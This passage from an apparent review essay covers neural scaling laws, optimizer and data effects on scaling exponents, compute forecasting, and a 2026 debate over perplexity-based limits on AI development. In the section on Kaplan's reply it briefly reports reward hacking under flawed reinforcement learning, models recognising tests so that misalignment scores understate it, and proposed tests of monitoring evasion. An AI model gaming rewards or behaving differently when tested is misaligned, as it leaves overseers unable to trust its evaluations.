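The larger problem is how far the lines are extrapolated. The biggest transformer in the experiments used at most about 2 × 10^17 operations, about 60,000 times less than the 2023 model. If the 2023 model is 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM, the matching LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 operations, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM in the experiments. The range from 485 to 35,860, which comes from changing the exponent gap by 25%, depends on both lines staying straight over that whole distance. The transformer exponent of 0.093 is also well below the values fitted to Chinchilla's larger runs, which suggests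 that the lines might not stay straight.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

### Optimizers in theory

An optimizer turns gradients into parameter updates. AdamW, a version of Adam, rescales each parameter's update separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once. It breaks the update into independent directions and gives them all roughly the same size, so that a few directions don't dominate.

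Two theories from 2026 imply that this should change an exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) uses the random-feature model that Maloney and colleagues analysed. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with the variance of the i-th proportional to i^(−(1+s)), and the network trains only its output layer, so the problem is a linear regression. Ramani and Jain fitted the exponent for model size, N, using networks of 200 to 5,000 features and simplified versions of real optimizers. Their most powerful method, the natural gradient, corrects fully for unequal variance across directions.

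| Method | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Gradient descent learns the strong directions first and has barely started on the weak ones when training stops. Methods that equalise the directions let the model learn all of them at similar speeds, so a larger model can use its extra features.

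But the table mixes up model size and training time. Ramani and Jain ran gradient descent for 2,000 steps at every size, but solved the natural-gradient case directly. In a linear regression, gradient descent with enough steps should reach much the same solution. The low exponents therefore show how far 2,000 steps fall short for larger models, and longer training might close the gap. They argue that the effect is more than a difference in speed, but their heuristic derivation is about how fast each direction converges.

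Ramani and Jain's value of s for language is also doubtful. They put it at about 1, citing Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. But their variances fall as i^(−(1+s)), so an inverse relation corresponds to s near 0. At s = 0.25 the stand-ins for Muon and AdamW differ by only 0.05, so with s near 0 the model predicts a small difference for language.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, analysed a network that stores facts, such as the capital of France, using a single matrix and a softmax. Under gradient descent, the loss on each fact falls as 1/(p·t), where p is the fact's frequency and t is the number of steps, so rare facts slow the fall in total loss. Under a version of Muon without momentum, all the facts improve at the same rate and the loss falls exponentially.

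They then added random errors to the labels and made the frequencies of groups of facts fall as a power law with exponent β > 1. In this setting, the excess loss under Muon falls about as fast as 1/T², where T is the length of training, while under gradient descent it can't fall faster than about T^(−(1 − 1/β)). Kühn and colleagues derived the same exponent, 1 − 1/β, for a stream of separate sub-tasks.

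This softmax network does not follow the cube-root law because every question has one right answer and all wrong answers are equally unlikely, so there are no near-ties. Text is full of near-ties, which would slow Muon too. By the reasoning behind the cube-root law, an optimizer taking fixed-size steps with no gradient noise would spread the logits at a constant rate, and the near-tie loss would fall as 1/τ, still a much better exponent than 1/3. The proofs also compare Muon with plain gradient descent, which language-model developers would not use even without Muon.

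### Optimizers in practice

Measurements on language models have not found a steeper slope. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI added weight decay to the Muon optimizer and rescaled its updates to suit the shape of each matrix. They trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with both Muon and AdamW, dividing compute between model size and training data in roughly the Chinchilla proportions. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The fitted loss curves, where C is training compute, were 2.506/C^0.052 for Muon and 2.608/C^0.054 for AdamW.

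The true exponents for Muon and AdamW are probably close, although these curves, taken literally, mean that Muon's gain shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. Neither fit includes a loss floor, L0, and leaving it out flattens the lower curve more. If the true exponent is 1/6 for both optimizers, L0 is 1.76 and AdamW's loss is 2.5 nats, a method with a gain of 2 would have an apparent exponent of 0.045, against 0.049 for AdamW. The measured difference is half that size and in the same direction.

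These five models span only about a sixteenfold range of compute, but that is enough to rule out a large change in the exponent. If Muon made the training term fall as 1/τ, the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 1/4, and the gain would have grown 2.5 times across that range.

A more careful study found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers separately and compared them on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data. Changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made training nearly twice as fast, so many published twofold gains may reflect a badly tuned baseline. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For Muon and similar methods, the speed-up fell from 1.4 times at the smallest model size to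 1.1 times at the largest, where these methods no longer improved the models' average score on ten benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that were right, Muon would have the lower coefficient at small scale but the worse exponent, the opposite of what the theories imply.

Wen and colleagues' results fit poorly with the simplest form of Liu and Gore's law. When two models of the same size have the same loss, the width, depth and floor terms cancel, so the gain in data should be (c_D/c_D′)³ at every model size. But the gain they measured fell with model size and rose with the amount of data. Either the optimizer also affects the size terms, or tuning became less reliable at larger scale. They did extrapolate the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones,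 and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Under the Chinchilla coefficients, a gain of 1.1 at this size corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats, which is less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds.

Tuning is less of a problem if good settings carry over from small models to large ones. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, split each weight matrix into a direction of fixed length and a set of adjustable scales, with a separate learning-rate control for each. The best learning rate then stayed nearly constant as models grew wider. With Muon as the base optimizer, their method matched AdamW's loss with about half the compute on mixture-of-experts models with 270 to 810 million active parameters, and it stayed ahead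 across the range of compute tested. That looks like a lower coefficient, though the range was at most about eighteenfold. They also transferred the baselines' settings by a rule without checking that it held exactly.

An optimizer can change the scaling of something other than the loss. The 2026 paper *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* examines the rank of learned representations, roughly the number of independent directions they use. The exponent for one measure of rank was at least 0.80 with Muon at every learning rate tested, and at most 0.44 with AdamW. The two optimizers' loss curves are nearly parallel, so steeper growth in rank evidently doesn't have to produce a steeper fall in loss.

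Saving compute also does not always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW won on language models at equal training time because the standard Muon code took more than half of the running time. Liu, Su and colleagues put the optimizer's share at 1% to 3% in large distributed runs, so this penalty seems to depend heavily on scale and implementation.

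The comparison between AdamW and plain gradient descent supports the same conclusion as those with Muon. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same exponent for both optimizers, despite AdamW's gain of 1.67. The match between the exponents is rough because the gradient-descent runs were unstable and the loss curve bent slightly at the start.

### Changing the data

If the data determine the exponent, as the theories of 2020 to 2026 suggest, choosing better text could be the easiest way to change it. The clearest recent experiment comes from particle physics, where researchers can simulate as much data as they like. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 12 sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, to classify jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons leave behind in a collision.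 They pretrained each model on 25.6 million simulated jets, then trained it to tell ten kinds of jet apart.

| Data for the first stage | Growth of best model size | Growth of best data size |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | C^0.52 | C^0.48 |
| Ordinary quark and gluon jets | C^0.53 | C^0.47 |
| The same, plus jets from hypothetical particles that decay into two parts | C^0.27 | C^0.74 |
| The same, plus jets from decays into three or four parts | C^0.22 | C^0.78 |

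The exponents in this table describe how to split compute, and Uslu and colleagues don't report how fast the loss falls with compute at the best split. Since the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)), the last row implies that the parameter exponent a is about 3.5 times the data exponent b, whereas the two are nearly equal without a first stage. The ratio could have risen because a rose, which would improve the returns from compute, or because b fell, which would worsen them.

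The first stage could also produce the shift without changing either exponent. It gives every model a head start on the target task, worth perhaps millions of extra examples. While that head start is large compared with the second-stage data, adding data lowers the loss less than the underlying law predicts, so b looks too small. The effect would fade with more second-stage data. A first stage on ordinary jets produced no such shift, which fits this explanation because ordinary jets have little in common with most of the target classes. Uslu and colleagues didn't separate the variety of the first-stage data from its similarity to the target task.

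Two earlier studies of jet classification that they cite give better evidence that physics data can change the slope. One found exponents of 0.44 for parameters and 0.22 for data, which combine into a compute exponent of about 0.15. The ATLAS collaboration, using a larger and more realistic dataset, found 0.68 and 0.07, which combine into about 0.06. The tasks in these two studies differ much more than two samples of web text do, as do the words and images of Hestness and colleagues.

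Selecting data can in principle make the loss fall faster than any power law. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2022 that the loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data if a good enough rule decides which examples to keep. Power laws arise partly because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned, and discarding the repeats keeps each added example informative. However, the amount of data here includes only the examples kept, and a developer has to collect and score a much larger pool to find them. Nobody has shown an exponential law for large language models.

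For web text, the known gains look like changes in the coefficient. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues found a tenfold gain in efficiency from a newly filtered dataset. Most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, for runs between 10^20 and 10^22 operations. Such gains are harder to measure than gains from optimizers, because each dataset has its own L0 and the f(C) formula assumes a common one. Researchers have to compare the models on a shared test, and a dataset that resembles the test more closely will seem more efficient.

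### Candidates for a new class

Liu and Gore's law makes it possible to work out how much a change in any one term would be worth. To shrink the whole reducible loss by a factor of x, each term has to shrink by x. If the exponents for width, depth and data are a_m, a_ℓ and b, this takes x^(1/a_m) times the width, x^(1/a_ℓ) times the depth and x^(1/b) times the data. Compute is proportional to m²ℓD, so

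1/α = 2/a_m + 1/a_ℓ + 1/b

With today's exponents the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The training term contributes half of it, so it is the best target. The table compares possible changes by how much their gain over today's models would grow.

| Change | α | Growth of the gain per million-fold compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | none | Liu and Gore's law |
| Depth term falls as 1/ℓ³ | 3/16 | 4.6 times | Small networks on a smooth path |
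| Depth term falls exponentially | 1/5 | 10 times | Liu's sketch |
| Training term falls as τ^(−1/2) | 1/5 | 10 times | Toy model with rarer near-ties |
| Training term falls exponentially | 1/3 | 1,000 times | Liu's sketch |
| Both terms fall exponentially | 1/2 | 10,000 times | Liu's sketch |

Looped transformers save parameters but not compute, because each extra pass through a layer uses as much compute as a new layer. If the passes behaved like the averaging layers of an ordinary transformer, α would stay at 1/6 and only the depth coefficient could change, as Liu and Gore expect. Looping would raise α only if reusing the weights made the depth term fall faster. Liu and colleagues' small networks reached an exponent near 3 when the teacher network's layers all had the same weights, but that task was smooth by construction, and language may not be.

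The design by Chen and colleagues that adds layers during training is the nearest thing to a measured change in the exponent among language models. Its gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55, which is growth of about C^0.04. If the standard transformer's exponent is 1/6, the new one is about 0.173. If the trend continued, the gain would grow by a factor of 1.7 for each million-fold increase in C. A change that small is hard to tell apart from better tuning at the larger sizes.

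### A steeper slope against a lower line

If a method raises α from 1/6 to 1/5 and matches today's models at 10^21 operations, its gain grows as C^(1/6) and reaches 10 at 10^27 operations. Lowering the coefficient by 11% instead gives a gain of 2 at every scale.

The steeper method overtakes the other when C^(1/6) has doubled, at 64 times the compute of the tie. To overtake a constant gain of g, it needs g^6 times the compute of the tie, which is 729 times for a gain of 3 and a million times for a gain of 10. The four transformer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues reverted had a combined gain of 1.33, which the steeper method would pass after less than a sixfold increase in compute.

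The steeper method would take longer to find than the coefficient improvement. At 10^21 operations, the reducible loss in the running example is 0.54 nats. A hundredfold increase in compute brings it to 0.25 with an exponent of 1/6 and 0.21 with 1/5. The difference is under 0.04 nats, less than twice the variation between random seeds. The coefficient improvement would lower the loss by 0.06 nats at 10^21 operations, before any increase in compute.

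## What fixed exponents imply for forecasts of returns from training compute

A forecaster can use a scaling law to predict the loss a planned training run will reach, or the compute a target loss will require. With a compute exponent of 1/6, a small change in a coefficient has little effect on the predicted loss but a large effect on the predicted compute. Forecasters therefore still need accurate coefficients when the exponents are fixed, and at large scale an accurate floor, L0, matters even more.

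### How much compute a lower coefficient saves

Solving Liu and Gore's compute law for C gives

C = (c_C/(L − L0))^6

Substituting their formula for c_C shows how much each underlying coefficient contributes:

C = 31,104 · c_D³ · c_m² · c_ℓ / (L − L0)^6

The powers 3, 2 and 1 come from how much a developer can shrink the tokens, width or depth when a coefficient falls. In a model with the best shape and token ratio, the training, width and depth terms make up fixed shares of the reducible loss, so a target loss sets a separate target for each term. If c_D falls by 10%, the training term reaches its target with 0.9³, or 73%, of the tokens. If c_m falls by 10%, the model can be 10% narrower, which removes 19% of its parameters. If c_ℓ falls by 10%, the model needs 10% fewer layers. Compute is proportional to m²ℓD, so it falls by 27%, 19% and 10% respectively.

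| Coefficient cut by 10% | Compute saved at the same loss |
|---|---|
| Data, c_D | 1.37 times |
| Width, c_m | 1.23 times |
| Depth, c_ℓ | 1.11 times |
| Compute, c_C (the same as cutting all three) | 1.88 times |

The sixth power also magnifies the differences between model families that Liu and Gore call modest. Pythia's c_C is 2,964 and Chinchilla's is 1,605. The sixth power of that ratio is about 40, so, taken literally, Pythia's recipe needs about 40 times as much compute as Chinchilla's to reach the same reducible loss. The data coefficient accounts for a factor of 8, the depth coefficient for 2.4 and the width coefficient for 2. Lowering Pythia's c_C by one standard error reduces the total factor to 20, and raising it by one standard error increases the factor to 72.

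Most of that factor may come from differences between the families in tokenizer, test set and batch size, rather than in the quality of the recipe. Suppose one tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token and the model predicts the text equally well. The loss per token is then 10% higher and the run contains fewer tokens, so under the formula the method would appear to need 1.6 times the compute. Batch size alone is unlikely to explain Pythia's high c_D. If the learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size, the batch would have to be 64 times too large to explain the whole factor of 8.

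The floor L0 also differs, at 1.785 for Chinchilla and 1.542 for Farseer. A loss of 2.0 nats is 0.22 above Chinchilla's floor and 0.46 above Farseer's, so it is a much harder target for Chinchilla. The compute formula is therefore best suited to comparing recipes that share a tokenizer, a test set and a floor.

### A forecast from two fits to the same runs

Even within one family, different estimates of the coefficients can give very different forecasts. Liu and Gore fit the Chinchilla runs in two ways. The fit with separate width and depth terms (here the shape fit) has c_C = 1,605 and L0 = 1.785, and the fit with a single model-size term (the size fit) has c_C = 1,710 and L0 = 1.762. The forecasts below are calculated from these published coefficients.

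| Training compute | Loss, shape fit | Loss, size fit | Gap between fits | Loss removed by the last tenfold of compute (size fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.293 | 2.303 | 0.010 | 0.253 |
| 10^23 | 2.021 | 2.013 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 10^25 | 1.894 | 1.879 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| 10^27 | 1.836 | 1.816 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

At 10^21 operations, within the range of the Chinchilla runs, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by less than the variation between random seeds. The fits cross near 10^22, and the gap then widens towards 0.023 nats, the difference between their loss floors. By 10^27, the gap is four-fifths as large as the reduction in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute.

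The two fits differ much more in the compute they predict. A loss of 1.836 takes 10^27 operations under the shape fit and 1.6 × 10^26 under the size fit, about 6.4 times less. A loss of 1.816 takes 10^27 operations under the size fit and 19 times as many under the shape fit. A loss of 1.78 would take about 7 × 10^29 operations under the size fit, but it is below the shape fit's floor, so under that fit no amount of compute would reach it.

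The floor, L0, causes most of this trouble. In the size fit, raising L0 by 0.01 nats raises the compute needed to reach a given loss by 12% for a run at 10^21 operations and by a factor of 3.4 for one at 10^27. Near the floor, the reducible loss is a small difference between two larger numbers, and the sixth power amplifies any error in that difference. The stated uncertainties on the two floors, 0.006 and 0.003, don't cover the gap between them.

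Fixing the exponents still narrows the spread of forecasts. In the earlier example with three plausible floors and free exponents, forecasts at 10^26 operations were 0.2 nats apart, while these two fits are 0.018 nats apart at the same point. A small error in the exponent would also change the forecast less than uncertainty about the floor does. If the true exponent were 0.161, the value that Farseer's free fit implies, and the loss at 10^21 stayed the same, the size fit's forecast at 10^27 would rise by only 0.004 nats.

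If exponents are fixed, they give good forecasts of loss far beyond the data but poor forecasts of the compute needed to reach a particular loss. Developers need the compute forecast to decide how large a cluster to build. No one has published a dense set of runs near 10^27 FLOP, and the largest Chinchilla runs used nearly 200,000 times less compute.

### Progress as a multiplier or as a change of slope

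Forecasts also need a term for better methods, since developers improve their algorithms while they add compute. The usual approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes, is to treat a better method as a multiplier on compute that is the same at every scale. The paper's team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models on one capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks, and fitted

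capability = k · log(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If capability is minus the logarithm of the reducible loss, the scaling law has the same form, with k corresponding to the exponent α and b to −log c.

The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The annual saving is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), a factor of about 6. The plausible range is 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because k is uncertain. LLaMA 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which implies a saving of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20 times. When k is lower, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms.

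If the difference in k between generations is real, the slope does change. But each estimate is based on four models, and the team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value. The team had too little data to test whether progress raises k. If it does, the annual saving would be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21.

A recent disclosure suggests how much forecasts depend on this term. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, some with far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms and warned that laws that apply only above 10^26 operations could miss capable models. A forecast based on compute alone would have underestimated these models.

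### What a change of slope does to models of automated research

The choice between a multiplier and a slope matters most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

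1. the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
2. how much research effort grows when models become more capable;
3. how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

They set the return to research at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They took the third number from scaling studies, which show the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined benchmark score) rising by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and think it has been rising.

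If algorithms improve threefold a year and progress only lowers coefficients, c_C has to fall by 17% every year, since 3^(−1/6) is 0.83. After five years it would be 60% lower. Liu and Gore don't say how far any coefficient can fall, so their work gives no reason to expect the decline to continue or to stop.

The third number also relies on an assumption about exponents. Scaling studies measure how capability responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues use that as the response to algorithms, which works only if a better algorithm acts like extra compute at every scale. That is true under Liu and Gore's hypothesis but not under the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite for estimates of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale.

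The size of the error depends on whether the forecaster mixes scales. If algorithms improve 2.5 times a year, the return to research falls to 0.83 and the productivity threshold rises from 15% to 18%. Using the small-scale rate of 1.5 with the same response to compute, 6.5, would raise the threshold to 42%. The 42% figure is wrong because improvements worth 1.5 times in small experiments are worth 2.5 times in a frontier model, so capability responds to them more strongly than 6.5 implies.

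The condition for a self-sustaining loop assumes that compute has stopped growing, but a better exponent, once found, brings further gains only when compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues argue that finding better exponents may also take large experiments. Coefficient improvements are easier to automate because small runs can reveal them. Fixed exponents would therefore make rapid automated progress easier to achieve per experiment, but they would rule out the larger gains from a steeper slope.

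### Whether developers on a fixed budget catch up

Suppose two developers benefit from the same advances in algorithms and hardware, but one spends more on training every year while the other's budget stays fixed. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the gap between them closes depends on the unit of measurement. They call the fixed-budget developer's systems "meek" models.

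The difference in loss between the two developers eventually shrinks toward zero because both losses approach the same floor. Suppose both start at 10^24 operations, where the size fit gives a reducible loss of 0.171. Shared progress is worth a factor of 3 in compute each year, and the richer developer also multiplies its actual compute by 4 each year. The difference in loss grows to about 0.05 nats in the fourth year and falls to 0.025 by the tenth. Over the same ten years, the ratio of the two reducible losses grows from 1 to 10.

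The capabilities index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the fixed-budget developer falls about 9 points further behind each year, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5. Fogelson and colleagues prove that when two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between their scores always vanishes if the score has an upper limit. If the score has no limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap vanishes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

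Fogelson and colleagues add that scale-dependent progress would not change these long-run results, because it acts like a faster growth rate for the richer developer. It would still matter for a long time. In the earlier example, where the method's exponent is 1/5, the gain roughly triples between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, so that thousandfold gap in compute would act like a gap of about 3,200 times. Improvements to a coefficient, by contrast, give both developers the same multiplier.

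### From loss to ability

Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but people mostly want to know what tasks it can do. Fogelson and colleagues connect the two with a simple argument. They assume that a task takes T tokens, that every token has to be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the reducible loss. The chance of success is then e^(−LT), and when failures are rare the failure rate is about LT. Halving it requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute with Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponents and 64 times with an exponent of 1/6.

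The argument explains why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it predicts the scores themselves poorly. With the size fit's reducible loss of 0.054 at 10^27 operations, a 100-token answer would succeed less than 1% of the time, whereas current models write much longer programs that work. Much of the average loss on web text comes from tokens that don't matter to a task, such as an author's choice between synonyms. Forecasting the error rate on a task therefore requires a separate coefficient, and possibly a separate exponent.

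Some evidence suggests that ability responds to compute much more strongly than this argument implies. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Under the same assumption of independent steps, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so doubling the horizon would also take 64 times the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates time horizon to its capability score with the formula exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), which fits well (R² = 0.85). Combined with the average k of 0.168, this formula implies that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, so tripling compute would roughly double it.

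The two parts of that calculation come from different sets of models, so the 0.62 is rough. But the gap between 3 times and 64 times is far too large to be noise. Either a model's ability to finish long tasks depends on roughly the fourth power of its reducible loss, or larger models also gain more from post-training. Either way, a forecaster can't convert a predicted loss into a predicted ability without fitting the relationship between them separately.

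### Perplexity as a yardstick for pacing AI

The link between loss and ability became a policy question in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by perplexity and agree on common limits based on it and other measurements. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 2, roughly as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

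Pachocki published the post on 22 November, and no other developer had agreed to the idea, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people on 30 November. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

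The argument for perplexity is that it has tracked large changes in ability. On code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which abilities would appear at which value. A limit on loss would also cover gains from better algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss.

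Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of the measure's weaknesses, and the compute law shows how serious it is. The table assumes an exponent of 1/6 for OpenAI's data and one of three arbitrary values for the floor. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed.

| Assumed floor, L0 | Effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute from 0.76 to 0.69 |
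|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times | 32 times |

If the floor is low, OpenAI could reach the middle of Pachocki's window by less than tripling its effective compute. If the floor is high, it would need about as much further progress as separates two model generations. A regulator could easily check a limit written in nats once a model exists, but couldn't tell from the limit how soon developers would reach it.

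Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the stages after pre-training. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research.

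### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Kaplan wrote that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit, which a complete regime would have to address.

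The strongest evidence is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in a news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026):

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch's, where 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, that gap corresponds to about a 30-fold increase. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models in the table but is not the most capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

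The comparison shows that loss alone can't rank models that received different amounts of reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim that new kinds of ability come from lower loss, because GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o. Pachocki had already listed reasoning as something that perplexity misses, and had proposed limits based on other measurements as well.

Kaplan also objects that a limit could lead developers who can't lower their loss to do more reinforcement learning, where flawed reward schemes can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. A limit would give developers an incentive to manipulate the loss itself, too. Anthropic's recent models with larger pre-trained bases showed less misalignment on automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models have become better at recognising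 tests, so the larger ones may be more misaligned than their scores suggest.

Comparing laboratories is a problem for any version of the proposal. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar point from Microsoft's AI chief and adds that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. Agreeing on a shared test set and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the problem, but a public test set could leak into training data.

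Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and audits by outsiders who work inside the companies. These measures would catch gains from reinforcement learning that a loss limit misses. Kaplan also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

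### Returns that the laws don't cover

The scaling laws in this debate describe only pre-training, and a growing part of progress comes from elsewhere. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the capabilities index grows almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. That timing suggests reinforcement learning contributed, but better data or models that spend more compute on each answer could also explain the speedup.

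Using more compute on each answer has its own returns. Fogelson and colleagues describe a common technique in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks a correct one. The logarithm of the success rate then approaches zero as a power of the number of attempts, so the curve has the same general form as the curve of benchmark accuracy against training compute. Studies of time horizons have found sharply diminishing returns to using more compute per answer.

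Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. A forecaster who knew α, c_C and L0 exactly could predict the loss of the next pre-trained model, but would have no public formula for how much the model's ability would improve if its developer doubled the compute for reinforcement learning.
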